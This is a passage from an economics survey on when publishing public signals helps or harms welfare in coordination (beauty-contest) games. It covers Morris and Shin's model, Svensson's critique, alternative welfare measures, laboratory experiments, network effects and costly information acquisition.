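More precise private signals always lower the loss in this model, but they also mean that a public signal must be more precise to lower it further. With r still at 0.75, publishing a signal of precision 0.25 lowers the loss from 2.5 to 2.24 if private precision is 0.4, but raises it from 1 to 1.25 if private precision is 1. A headquarters that trains its divisions to do better market research might therefore have to stop issuing a rough forecast that used to help them.

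### How poor must the public signal be?

Morris and Shin took their result as a warning to institutions whose announcements attract a lot of attention. Preliminary statistics arrive early but contain errors, and markets may react to the errors too. Morris and Shin mentioned that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures out of concern that noise in the monthly ones was making financial prices too volatile. As a rule of thumb, they said officials facing a well-informed private sector should publish more only if they can be confident that the information is very precise.

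In *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on their paper, Svensson (2006) accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion. Extra precision in the public signal can do harm only if the signal's error variance is more than eight times that of an agent's private signal. The threshold is eight only at r = 3/4, where it is lowest, and it rises to 10⅔ at r = 5/8 or 7/8. Svensson considered such a poor public signal extremely unlikely, because central banks spend far more than any private agent on collecting and analyzing data. He cited Christina and David Romer's finding that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

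Svensson proposed equal public and private precision as a cautious benchmark. Publishing then beats silence for every r below 1, because 2r − 1 is less than 1. He also pointed out that a central bank can never be completely silent, since some public information always exists, and this lowers the hurdle further. In the table, the loss is 1.25 at precisions of both 0.05 and 0.25. An institution that can't reduce public precision below 0.05 therefore gains from any signal with precision above 0.25, rather than the 0.5 needed to beat complete silence.

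Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), but added that the precision required to justify publishing can still be high when agents care mostly about matching. At r = 0.95, for instance, the public signal must be at least 90 percent as precise as the private signal, and even a signal of equal precision lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.91. They concluded that the question is empirical and the answer depends on the context.

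Svensson's argument is strongest for central banks and aggregate facts such as inflation. It applies less clearly to a firm whose headquarters compiles months-old figures while its managers watch demand every day. In such a firm, the public signal could easily be less than half as precise as the private ones, though less than an eighth as precise would still be unusual.

Morris and colleagues also questioned the assumption that all errors are independent. If a mistaken conventional wisdom has spread, private signals share an error, and the central bank's own data may contain it too. In their example, two agents with r = 0.5 have private signals that partly share an error. The bank has two equally precise measurements, one containing the shared error and one independent of it. It can publish either its best estimate from both measurements or the independent measurement alone.

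The best estimate has half the error variance of the independent measurement, but publishing it leads to an expected loss of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for publishing the independent measurement alone. The best estimate contains an error that the agents' own signals also contain, and they give it a weight of 2/3 instead of 3/7. Both policies are better than silence, which leads to a loss of 0.5. Svensson answered in a footnote that a bank that averaged the private signals would pick up only half as much of the shared error. Publishing the best estimate is then clearly preferable, with a loss of 0.20. The example shows that a more precise signal can be worse than a less precise one, depending on how the bank's errors are related to everyone else's.

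The model also assumes that the central bank can only communicate. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the bank influence the economy through policy actions too. They found that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's original conclusion, because a bank that can act on its information has less need to share it.

### Whether mismatches should count as losses

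Another objection concerns how Morris and Shin measure welfare. Each agent loses when its action doesn't match the others', but the term L̄ removes these losses from total welfare. George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan, Christian Hellwig, and Michael Woodford studied cases in which society as a whole benefits from coordination, and reached different conclusions from Morris and Shin. According to Svensson, more public information raises welfare in Angeletos and Pavan's economy with increasing returns to scale and in Hellwig's economy of monopolistically competitive firms.

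Woodford's version is the easiest to compare with the original. As Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, restate it, each agent's loss is

(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² + rLᵢ,

without L̄. A single agent in a large population can't affect L̄, so behavior doesn't change and agents still give the public signal too much weight for estimating the state. But the principal now also gains when their actions move together. The next table compares the two measures for the same equilibrium, again with r = 0.75 and τ_x = 1. The scales differ, so only the changes within each column are comparable.

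| Public precision τ_y | Loss if only adaptation counts | Loss if mismatches count too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The signal that is most harmful under Morris and Shin's measure is quite valuable under Woodford's. More generally, when the loss gives mismatches the same weight as the agents do, more public precision lowers the loss for every r and every pair of precisions.

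Baeriswyl and Cornand (2011), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, connect the two measures with a single formula. Their principal's loss is the variance of actions around the average action, plus λ times the squared gap between the average action and the state. Publishing beats silence when

τ_y/τ_x > λ − 2(1 − r).

Morris and Shin's measure is the case λ = 1, which gives the earlier break-even condition. Woodford's corresponds to λ = (1 − r)/(1 + r), which always makes the right-hand side negative, so any public signal is worth publishing. A λ above 1 means that the principal minds shared errors more than independent ones. This might be true of a company that buys its sugar centrally, because divisions that order too much offset those that order too little. With r = 0.75 and λ = 2, a public signal has to be 1.5 times as precise as the private ones to be worth publishing.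 A public signal of equal precision, which is Svensson's benchmark, would no longer be precise enough.

In the extreme case, the principal cares only about the average action. Morris and Shin find that, with a finite but large number of agents, the principal then wants them to rely mostly on their private signals. With infinitely many agents, the private errors cancel out completely, so the average action is perfect without a public signal and any imperfect public signal does harm.

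The right measure depends on why the agents want to match. Traders who profit by guessing market sentiment ahead of others gain what others lose, so it is reasonable to leave mismatches out of the total. If similar recipes save the drinks company money on ingredients, mismatches cost the company money and belong in the total.

*Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* shows that even when welfare counts mismatches, a public signal can lower total welfare if agents differ in whom they want to match. This never happens when all agents have equally strong wishes to match, or when each pair's wishes to match each other are equally strong. In the paper's simplest example, Ann has just joined a team and wants to follow Bob, while Bob and Carol want to match each other and ignore Ann. If Bob and Carol care enough about matching, they rely so heavily on the public signal that Bob's action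 ends up further from the state. That makes it harder for Ann to be close to both Bob and the state, and can leave her worse off than if there were no public signal, but only if private signals are more than about four times as precise as the public one.

### What people do in the laboratory

All these results assume that agents reason through infinitely many levels of guesses about each other's guesses. Economists have tested this assumption by giving people both public and private signals, paying them according to the model's losses, and measuring the weight they give to each signal.

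Cornand and Heinemann ran 18 sessions with 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg. In each round the computer paired participants at random and drew a number between 50 and 450 for each pair. Both members saw the same hint, and each also saw a private one. Every hint lay within 10 units of the true number, with all values in that range equally likely, so the two kinds of hint were equally precise. Participants then chose a number, and lost points for its squared distance from the true number, from their partner's choice, or from both. Cornand and Heinemann varied r by changing how much each distance counted. After each round, participants saw the true number and their partner's choice.

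When the public and private signals are equally precise, the predicted weight on the public signal is 1/(2 − r). The table compares this prediction with the average weights that participants used. The ranges include averages from different sets of sessions and, except at r = 0, from the first and second halves of each treatment.

| Coordination weight r | Predicted weight on public signal | Observed weight |
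|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.51–0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67–0.82 |

Participants weighted the two hints almost equally, as they should, when they only had to estimate the number. They gave the public hint more weight as matching became more important, but less than the theory predicts. At r = 0.25 and 0.5, their choices did not move closer to equilibrium with practice. Even at r = 1, where only matching counted and both partners could have chosen the public hint, most groups kept giving some weight to the private one.

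One possible explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead about each other's choices. Someone at level 1 chooses their best estimate of the state and ignores the other player. Someone at level 2 responds to a partner at level 1, which means putting a weight of 0.625 on the public signal when r = 0.5. Almost all the groups at r = 0.25 and 0.5 put less weight on the public signal than level 2 implies.

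Another explanation is that people underestimate how much a public signal reveals about other people's beliefs. Cornand and Heinemann tested this by asking participants to guess their partner's estimate of the number. The correct weight on the public signal in this guess was 0.75. Participants gave it 0.72 if they had already played the matching game, but only 0.57 if they hadn't. The published version, *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games* (2013), emphasizes this mistake. In the working paper, Cornand and Heinemann calculated that the mistake was too small to explain the whole gap between observed and predicted weights.

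Limited reasoning also explains behavior in only some settings. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2014), in *Level-k reasoning in a generalized beauty contest*, tested level-k models in a variant of Morris and Shin's game. The models predicted choices well when players had the same information and a strong reason to match each other, but much less well otherwise.

Cornand and Heinemann prove that if people stop at level 2, more precise public information can't do harm, even under Morris and Shin's measure of welfare. Publishing the signal is better than withholding it as long as agents give it less than twice the best weight. At level 2, they give it at most 1 + r times the best weight, which is always less than twice. At level 3 the limit is 1 + r + r², which exceeds 2 once r is above about 0.62, so publishing can then do harm. In full equilibrium the limit is 1/(1 − r), or four times the best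 weight at r = 0.75.

In one case, private information rather than public information can be harmful. If mismatches count as losses, as in Woodford's version, and people reason only to level 2, they rely too much on their private signals. Cornand and Heinemann find that more precise private signals can then raise the loss, if r is above 0.6 and private signals are less than three times as precise as the public one.

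Baeriswyl and Cornand tested a stronger wish to match (r = 0.85) with 126 participants in fixed groups of seven. When the public and private signals were equally precise, participants gave the public signal an average weight of 0.68, well above the best weight of 0.5 but below the predicted 0.87. In another six groups, errors could be as large as 15 in the public signal but only 10 in the private signals. These groups gave the public signal an average weight of 0.74, against a prediction of 0.82.

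The second comparison is less reliable than the first. The prediction of 0.82 assumes a best weight of 0.4, which is based on the ratio of the largest possible errors, 10 to 15. If the weights are based on the variances of the errors instead, the best weight is 0.31 and the predicted weight is 0.75, almost exactly what these groups chose. Either way, these participants gave more weight to a less precise public signal than the other groups gave to a more precise one. This is the reverse of what theory predicts, and it suggests that people may not take much account of precision.

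Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014) examined this directly in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, with 108 participants in Lyon in 18 groups of six. The private signal was always within 10 units of the true number, while the public signal was within 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the stage. In every round, participants first gave their best estimate of the number, then chose an action in the matching game. Twelve groups played with r = 0.85 and six with r = 0.5.

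The table shows two benchmarks for the weight on the public signal. One is Cornand and Baeriswyl's full Bayesian prediction. The other is the best weight for agents who use the same weight in every round, which follows from the equilibrium formula and the error variances.

| Largest public error | Task | Full Bayesian weight | Best fixed weight | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Estimate | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
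| 5 | Action, r = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Action, r = 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 10 | Estimate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | Action, r = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | Action, r = 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 | Estimate | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 20 | Action, r = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 20 | Action, r = 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

At every level of precision, participants gave the public signal more weight in their actions than in their estimates, as Morris and Shin's theory predicts. But they gave too little weight to precise public signals and too much to imprecise ones, even when they were only estimating the number and had no reason to match anyone.

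The full Bayesian benchmark exaggerates these mistakes somewhat, because it assumes that participants exploit the hard limits on the errors. For example, if public errors can reach 20 and the two signals are within 10 units of each other, the public signal adds no information about the number beyond the private signal, so its correct weight in the estimate is zero. Few people would notice this, and it would not happen with normally distributed errors. Measured against the best fixed weight, the mistakes are smaller but mostly remain. The exception is the action at r = 0.85 with the least precise public signal, where participants were very close to the benchmark.

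Cornand and Baeriswyl did not analyze welfare, but their averages allow a rough estimate of it. With the least precise public signal, if agents ignored it and followed their private signals, the expected squared distance between their actions and the true number would be about 33. If they all gave the public signal the average observed weight in every round, this distance would be about 55 at r = 0.85 and 40 at r = 0.5. Publishing the signal would therefore reduce welfare in both cases under Morris and Shin's measure, although in equilibrium it can never do so at r = 0.5. At the other two precisions, the observed weights are low enough for publishing to help.

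The laboratory evidence therefore supports Svensson for public signals that are at least as precise as private ones, because people overreact to them less than the theory predicts. The evidence on poor public signals is less reassuring. Cornand and Baeriswyl cite an earlier experiment by Donald Dale and John Morgan in which participants gave too much weight to an inaccurate public signal and did worse as a result. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) reports a later experiment in which participants chose how much attention to pay to each signal. They again reacted less to public disclosures than the theory predicts, which the researchers attributed partly to inattention.

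These results also cast doubt on adding noise as a way to make agents more cautious. In theory, agents give a noisier signal less weight. Participants in Lyon reduced the weight, but by too little to offset the extra noise. Cornand and Baeriswyl suggest that withholding inaccurate public information entirely may be wiser than publishing it.

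## Which differences in aims make precision harmful

Agents behave identically in Morris and Shin's model and in Woodford's, but a noisy public signal can harm the principal only in Morris and Shin's. Later work established how far, and in which direction, the agents' aims must differ from the principal's for precision to be harmful.

### Two degrees of coordination

Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study a large class of games that includes both versions. Many identical agents receive public and private signals about a common state θ, and each agent's quadratic payoff can depend on the state, its own action, and the average and spread of everyone's actions. In every such game, an agent's best action puts weight 1 − α on its expectation of the action everyone would choose if they all knew the state, and weight α on its expectation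 of the average action. The weight α, called the *equilibrium degree of coordination*, equals r in Morris and Shin's game. It is negative when agents want to differ from one another, as when firms prefer to expand while their rivals cut back.

Angeletos and Pavan examine whether agents coordinate too much by imagining a planner who can tell all agents how to use their information but cannot pass information between them. The planner's best rule has the same form as the agents' own but uses a different weight, α*, called the *efficient degree of coordination*. Agents who wanted to match with weight α* would follow the planner's rule without being told.

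This weight reflects a choice between two kinds of error. Noise in the public signal moves the average action away from where it should be, which Angeletos and Pavan call volatility. Noise in the private signals scatters actions around the average, which they call dispersion. Agents who care more about matching rely more on the public signal, so volatility rises and dispersion falls. The efficient degree is

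α* = 1 − (cost of a unit of volatility)/(cost of a unit of dispersion).

In Morris and Shin's model, error in the average action and dispersion across agents harm the principal equally, so the principal's preferred weight on matching is α* = 0 and any wish among agents to match each other is excessive. With Woodford's losses, dispersion does more harm and α* = 2r/(1 + r). This is larger than r, the weight agents themselves put on matching, so they coordinate too little.

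Suppose that fully informed agents would do exactly what the principal wants, as in both of these games. If a unit of dispersion costs 1, the expected loss is

[(1 − α*)τ_y + (1 − α)²τ_x]/[τ_y + (1 − α)τ_x]²,

where τ_y and τ_x are the public and private precisions. Differentiating with respect to τ_y shows that more public precision can do harm only if

α > (1 + α*)/2.

The agents' degree of coordination must therefore be more than halfway from the efficient degree to 1. In Morris and Shin's model, this gives the familiar threshold r = 1/2. Differentiating with respect to τ_x gives the same condition with α and α* swapped, so more private precision can do harm only if α* > (1 + α)/2, when agents care far too little about matching. If neither condition holds, more precision of either kind always helps, even though the agents' aims differ from the principal's.

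Angeletos and Pavan explain the harm by splitting a change in information into changes in *accuracy*, the precision of an agent's best estimate, and *commonality*, the correlation between different agents' errors. A more precise public signal raises both, while more precise private signals raise accuracy and lower commonality. Greater accuracy always helps if fully informed agents would do what the principal wants, but greater commonality may not help.

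The next table applies this to agents with α = 0.75 and private precision 1, who start without a public signal and then receive one of precision 0.125. The public signal raises accuracy from 1 to 1.125 and commonality from 0 to 1/9.

| Efficient degree α* | Loss without the signal | Loss if only commonality rose | Loss with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
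| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The top row shows Morris and Shin's game, where the shared error raises the loss by half and the gain in accuracy offsets only a third of that increase. In the bottom row, the agents coordinate exactly as much as they should, and commonality is an advantage.

Angeletos and Pavan's investment example shows that the wish to match others can even be too weak. Suppose each division of the drinks company decides how much to spend advertising a shared brand, and advertising by one division makes advertising by the others more effective. A division that spends k earns [(1 − a)θ + aK]k − k²/2, where K is average spending and a lies between 0 and 1/2. Here α = a and α* = 2a, because each division ignores how its own spending benefits the others. With a = 1/4, divisions that know θ each spend θ, although total profit would be highest if each spent 1.5θ. Errors in public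 forecasts of θ affect every division's spending, but Angeletos and Pavan prove that more precise public forecasts always raise total profit.

### When agents respond too strongly to the state itself

Precision can also do harm when agents have no desire to match each other's actions. In another of Angeletos and Pavan's examples, agents invest in response to two independent states, θ₁ and θ₂, and the private return to θ₂ exceeds the social return.

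In the drinks company, θ₁ could be the number of new customers that a unit of advertising attracts, and θ₂ the number it attracts who already drink something else. A fraction λ of the second group would otherwise have bought from another division. Each division then spends its estimate of θ₁ + θ₂, but the company wants it to spend θ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

News about θ₁ always helps. News about θ₂ changes profit per division by

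(1/2 − λ) × (variance of the divisions' estimate of θ₂),

so it does harm when λ is above 1/2, where the divisions' response is more than twice the ideal. If λ = 0.8 and θ₂ has variance 1, telling the divisions its exact value lowers profit by 0.3 per division. Private research into θ₂ is as harmful as a public report.

Angeletos and Pavan argued that the source of economic fluctuations might matter more for central bank transparency than whether markets coordinate too much, which had been the focus of debate. Forecasting a boom helps firms invest well if the boom comes from higher productivity. But if it comes from changes in a distortion, such as firms' markups, a better forecast may make firms respond more strongly to the distortion.

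### Eight types of game

Angeletos and Pavan's comparison with a planner explains why information helps or hurts, but it doesn't always give exact conditions. Ui and Yoshizawa (2013), in *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, derive such conditions by looking only at how the agents' actions vary. They split the variance of an action into two parts. The *common variance* is the covariance between two agents' actions, and the *idiosyncratic variance* is the rest. Up to a constant and a positive scale factor,

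welfare = ζ × (idiosyncratic variance) + η × (common variance).

The weights ζ and η depend on payoffs but not on signal precision. The common and idiosyncratic variances are variances of actions rather than errors, so they reflect how agents use what they learn. Common variance rises with both public and private precision. Idiosyncratic variance falls with public precision, because agents rely more on the signal they share, and it can rise or fall with private precision. More information therefore tends to help when η is large compared with ζ.

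When η isn't zero, the deciding ratio is

(1 − α)ζ/η.

The factor 1 − α appears because agents who care more about matching already have less idiosyncratic variance. For a team, whose members share one payoff, the ratio is 1. The table lists the four types that Ui and Yoshizawa mark with a plus. "Either" means the effect depends on the current precisions.

| Type | Weights and ratio | More public precision | More private precision | Best information |
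|---|---|---|---|---|
| +I | η > 0, ratio from 0 to 3/2 | Helps | Helps | Full |
| +II | η > 0, ratio above 3/2 and up to 2 | Either | Helps | Full |
| +III | η > 0, ratio above 2 | Either | Either | Noisy private signals only |
| +IV | ζ > 0, η ≤ 0 | Harms | Either | Noisy private signals only |

Reversing the signs of both weights gives types −I to −IV, in which every "helps" becomes "harms" and vice versa. The best policy is to give no information in types −I, −II and −III, and full information in type −IV. The public-good game in which contributors don't know their costs is type −I when it has at least three contributors, so any information lowers their total payoff.

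In Morris and Shin's game, the weights are proportional to 1 + r for idiosyncratic variance and 1 − r for common variance. The ratio is (1 − r)(1 + r)/(1 − r) = 1 + r, so the game is type +I up to r = 1/2 and type +II above that. It is never type +III, which is why more precise private signals always helped. For any game in which fully informed agents do what the principal wants, the ratio works out to

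2 − (1 − α)/(1 − α*),

which exceeds 3/2 exactly when α is more than halfway from α* to 1.

Ui and Yoshizawa stress that a strong wish to match is not harmful in itself. If α rises toward 1 while the parts of the payoff that agents cannot influence stay fixed, a game with positive ζ and η normally becomes type +I. In Morris and Shin's game, a higher r also strengthens the effects that agents have on each other but ignore, and these effects push the game into type +II.

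Competition between producers can be type +III. Suppose n firms each choose how much of the same drink to make and sell. The price falls by one unit for each unit of total output, and firm i's profit is (θ − total output) × aᵢ, where aᵢ is its output and θ is the strength of demand minus the unit cost. In equilibrium, each firm's expected profit from information equals the variance of its output, so ζ = η. Since α = −(n − 1)/2, the ratio is (n + 1)/2. The game is type +I with two firms, type +II with three and type +III with four or more.

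With five firms the ratio is 3, so under Ui and Yoshizawa's conditions, more public precision raises profits only if τ_y + τ_θ exceeds 9τ_x, and more private precision raises them only if that sum exceeds τ_x. Here τ_θ is the precision of the firms' prior belief about demand. The next table gives the gain in expected profit per firm when θ and the noise in each signal have variance 1.

| What the five firms learn about demand | Gain per firm |
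|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A public signal | 0.014 |
| One private signal each | 0.031 |
| The public signal and one private signal each | 0.029 |
| The exact state | 0.028 |

The five firms earn higher profits with noisy private signals than with exact knowledge of demand. When they all know that demand has risen by one unit, each produces 1/6 of a unit more, although their joint profit would be highest if each produced only 1/10 more. With the private signals, each firm raises its output by 1/8 on average, and the firms' separate errors partly cancel in total output. An industry association that wanted to raise its members' profits would therefore not publish a forecast of this quality if they already had such signals.

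A regulator who counts consumers' gains as well as profits would disagree, because Ui and Yoshizawa show that the sum of the two always rises with both kinds of precision, however many firms there are. The firms behave the same way in both calculations, so they and the regulator disagree only about whether to count consumers' gains.

Ui and Yoshizawa also used this approach to find counterexamples to Angeletos and Pavan's claims that more precise private information always raises total profits when many firms compete in quantities, and that more precise private or public information always does so when firms compete in prices. In one case of price competition, more private precision lowers profits whenever τ_x is less than an eighth of τ_y + τ_θ.

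### When some agents want to match more than others

In the games so far, all agents are alike. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, by Kota Murayama, lets them differ in whom they want to match and gives agent i the loss

(1 − Σⱼgᵢⱼ)(aᵢ − θ)² + Σⱼgᵢⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

where gᵢⱼ is how much i wants to match j. The wish need not be mutual. The principal minimizes the sum of these losses, so every mismatch counts, but a public signal can still do harm.

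Let γ = τ_x/(τ_x + τ_y) be the private signal's share of total precision. An agent who only wanted to estimate the state would give the public signal a weight of 1 − γ. In equilibrium, agent i gives it cᵢ times that weight, where

cᵢ = 1 + γ Σⱼgᵢⱼcⱼ.

cᵢ is agent i's *Katz–Bonacich centrality*, a standard measure of position in a network. It adds up all the chains of links that start at agent i, giving less weight to longer chains. The chains matter because an agent who wants to match Bob must also consider whom Bob wants to match. Each further step in a chain makes the public signal more useful for coordination.

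Without a public signal, everyone follows their private signal, and the expected squared gap between an action and the state is 1/τ_x. With one, agent j's gap is

[1 + (1 − γ)cⱼ(cⱼ − 2)]/τ_x.

An agent's action therefore ends up further from the state exactly when cⱼ is above 2, that is, when the agent gives the public signal more than twice the best weight. Anyone who wants to match this agent then has to choose between a target that has moved away from the state and the state itself. The public signal harms agent i if

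cᵢ² < Σⱼgᵢⱼcⱼ(cⱼ − 2).

The agent's own centrality must be low compared with that of the people they want to match.

Suppose Ann wants to match Bob with weight 0.3, and Bob and Carol want to match each other with weight 0.95 but ignore Ann. Let γ = 0.95, so private signals are 19 times as precise as the public one. Bob and Carol have the same centrality c, which solves c = 1 + 0.95 × 0.95 × c, so c = 10.26. Ann's centrality is 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 10.26 = 3.92. For Ann, the left-hand side of the condition is 3.92² = 15.4 and the right-hand side is 0.3 × 10.26 × 8.26 = 25.4, so the public signal harms her. The table gives the expected losses for τ_x = 1.

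| | Centrality | Weight on public signal | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3.92 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| Bob | 10.26 | 0.51 | 1.95 | 0.71 |
| Carol | 10.26 | 0.51 | 1.95 | 0.71 |
| Total | | | 5.20 | 3.23 |

The best weight on the public signal for estimating the state is 0.05. Bob and Carol use ten times that weight because this keeps their actions close together, and the expected squared gap between Bob's action and the state rises from 1 to 5.23. Ann ends up further from both of her targets, with her expected squared gap rising from 1 to 1.38 for the state and from 2 to 2.79 for Bob's action. She cannot avoid this harm by ignoring the public signal, because Bob would still follow it and her loss would be 2.57.

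With the other numbers unchanged, the signal harms Ann only when the weight she puts on matching Bob is between about 0.02 and 0.67. Below this range she hardly cares what Bob does, and above it she gains more from predicting him than she loses from his distance from the state.

The total loss still falls in this example, because Bob and Carol gain more than Ann loses. For the public signal to raise the total loss, more people must follow the central agents. Let dᵢ be the sum of everyone else's wishes to match agent i, known as i's in-degree. The total loss rises if

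Σᵢcᵢ[(1 − dᵢ)cᵢ + 2dᵢ] < 0.

This requires at least one agent with an in-degree dᵢ above 1 and a centrality above 2dᵢ/(dᵢ − 1), so someone must overreact strongly and have many followers. The signal still lowers the total loss with four people in Ann's position, but raises it slightly with five, from 10.40 to 10.43, and more with ten, from 16.9 to 19.4. A company in which many smaller divisions follow two closely linked flagship divisions fits this description better than one whose divisions all try to match each other.

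Whether Bob overreacts also depends on who follows him. If Ann didn't exist, a weight of 0.67 on the public signal would minimize Bob and Carol's total loss, so their actual weight of 0.51 would be too low. With Ann included, the best weight for Bob falls to 0.44, so 0.51 is too high. Bob behaves the same way in both cases because Ann's losses don't enter his own.

The conflict also affects who would share information voluntarily. Suppose the extra signal belongs to Ann, who can publish it or keep it private. Her loss is 1.25 if she keeps it private and 1.80 if she publishes it, so she keeps it private, although publishing would reduce the group's total loss from 5.15 to 3.23.

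*Social Value of Public Information in Large Network Games* (Murayama, 2025) finds that a public signal in a large network lowers welfare exactly when the average squared centrality is large enough. This can happen even if every agent's wish to match others is arbitrarily weak.

### Why too much coordination is harmless in one model and harmful in another

In Tamura's model, a principal who cares only about adaptation always gains from more precision, however much the agents want to match each other. But in Morris and Shin's game, the same difference in aims makes a public signal harmful.

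Tamura's agents have different local states and no private information, while Morris and Shin's have one common state and private signals. Changing one of these two features at a time shows which one matters.

A common state alone does not make precision harmful, because agents without private signals have no evidence of their own to underweight.

Suppose the local states still differ, but each of the two drinks divisions now has private information, knowing its own region's taste exactly and nothing about the other's. The tastes are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Each division puts weight β = 0.5 on matching the other, while the headquarters cares only about adaptation. Without an announcement, each division expects the other to choose zero on average, so it chooses 2/3 of its own taste. If the headquarters announces both tastes, each division chooses 3/4 of its own taste plus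 1/4 of the other's.

| What the divisions know beforehand | Loss without the announcement | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.25 |
| Their own region's taste | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The announcement leads to the same recipes and the same loss in both rows. In the first row, each division learns from it what its own customers want, and this gain far outweighs any distortion. In the second, each division already knows that and learns only what the other division will do. It uses this to match the other division's recipe, but headquarters doesn't value matching. A noisy announcement also does harm, in proportion to the share of uncertainty about the other region that it removes.

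Private information therefore reverses the answer. When agents have another source of information about their own circumstances, they use the public signal mainly to predict other agents, and they respond to it more than the principal would like. In Morris and Shin's game, this extra response takes weight away from the private signals. In the example with two divisions, it worsens a recipe by mixing in the other region's taste.

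The harm in that example is small and depends on the numbers. If β is above about 0.71, the announcement helps even though the divisions know their own tastes, because divisions that care this much about matching hold back a lot when they can't predict each other. At β = 0.5, the headquarters also gains from the announcement if its own weight on mismatch, β̃, is above about 0.04.

The two settings also give opposite results when agents coordinate too little. With local states and no private information, precision did harm when β̃ exceeded β + 1/4, because the agents cared too little about matching. In Angeletos and Pavan's games, more public precision always helps if α* ≥ α ≥ 0 and fully informed agents would do what the principal wants. The results differ because of the direction in which the public signal moves actions relative to one another.

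| Agents' situation | Effect of the public signal on the gaps between actions | Difference in aims that can make precision harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Different local states, no private information | Widens them, or leaves them unchanged if the news is about the average | Agents care too little about matching |
| Different local states, each agent knows their own | Narrows them | Agents care too much about matching |
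| One common state, private signals | Narrows them | Agents care too much about matching |
| One common state, no private information | None, because all actions are the same | None |

The same report can therefore pose opposite risks to a headquarters at different times. When its divisions know little about their own markets, a regional breakdown makes their decisions differ more, and the risk is that they care too little about coordinating. Once they have good research of their own, they learn mainly about each other from the breakdown and may follow each other too closely.

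## Costly precision and agents who gather their own information

So far, the principal could mostly make its signal more precise at no cost, and agents' private signals had a fixed precision. But a headquarters pays for its surveys, and its divisions can decide how much research to do once they know how precise the headquarters' figures are. When public precision is costly, an intermediate level of noise is optimal. When agents pay for private precision, a more precise public signal also saves them money, which can reverse the conclusion about whether it helps.

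### When the principal pays for precision

The two drinks divisions again know the average of their local states and receive a noisy measurement of the first region's taste. The headquarters' expected loss is σ²(1 − ωR), where ω is positive if news about the regional difference helps. Suppose each unit of precision p = 1/κ² costs c. A constant price suits a survey because the precision of a sample average is proportional to the number of people sampled.

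The revealed share is R = σ²p/(σ²p + 2), so the headquarters minimizes

σ² − ωσ⁴p/(σ²p + 2) + cp.

It should buy precision until the next unit reduces the loss by exactly what it costs, which gives 2ωσ⁴/(σ²p + 2)² = c. Solving for p gives

p = √(2ω/c) − 2/σ²

when this is positive. If ω is zero or negative, or if c is at least ωσ⁴/2, the headquarters should buy nothing.

The table shows the best choice for σ² = 1 and c = 0.02 when the divisions don't care about matching.

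| Principal's weight β̃ | ω | Best precision | Revealed share R | Loss including cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If precision were free, the headquarters would choose an exact signal in all four rows, so it accepts noise there only to save money. When precision is costly, it buys less precision as β̃ rises and stops buying any slightly before β̃ reaches the usual threshold of 1/4.

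The highest price worth paying, ωσ⁴/2, quadruples when the prior variance σ² doubles. A company whose regional tastes are hard to predict should therefore be willing to pay for research that would be too expensive for a company with stable markets.

### How public information crowds out private research

Divisions may also be able to buy information. Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, added this choice to Morris and Shin's game, in which all agents face one state θ and want to match each other with weight r. The principal first sets the public precision τ_y. Each agent observes τ_y and buys private precision at a cost of k per unit. The agents then receive their signals and act. Here τ_y includes whatever the agents knew at the start, which keeps the formulas short.

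An agent who puts weight 1 − w on a private signal of precision τ_x loses (1 − w)²/τ_x because of that signal's noise. One more unit of precision therefore saves about (1 − w)²/τ_x², and the agent buys until this saving equals k. Substituting the equilibrium weight gives

(1 − r)²/[τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x]² = k,

and therefore

τ_x = 1/√k − τ_y/(1 − r).

Agents buy nothing once τ_y reaches (1 − r)/√k.

Economists call this fall in private research *crowding out*. A better public signal leads each agent to rely less on private evidence, so reducing errors in that evidence is worth less. If agents only wanted to estimate the state (r = 0), each extra unit of public precision would displace one unit of private precision. Agents who also want to match each other's actions know that everyone else now follows the public signal more closely. Their own research therefore predicts the others' actions less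 well, so they cut it further, and each agent's cut gives the others another reason to cut. With r = 0.75, one unit of public precision displaces four units of private precision, and each agent ends up knowing less about the state.

*Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) extends the analysis to games with many other payoffs. Szkup (2012) noted in a discussion of that work that crowding out again grows with the agents' wish to match. Szkup and Trevino (2026) solve a two-player version.

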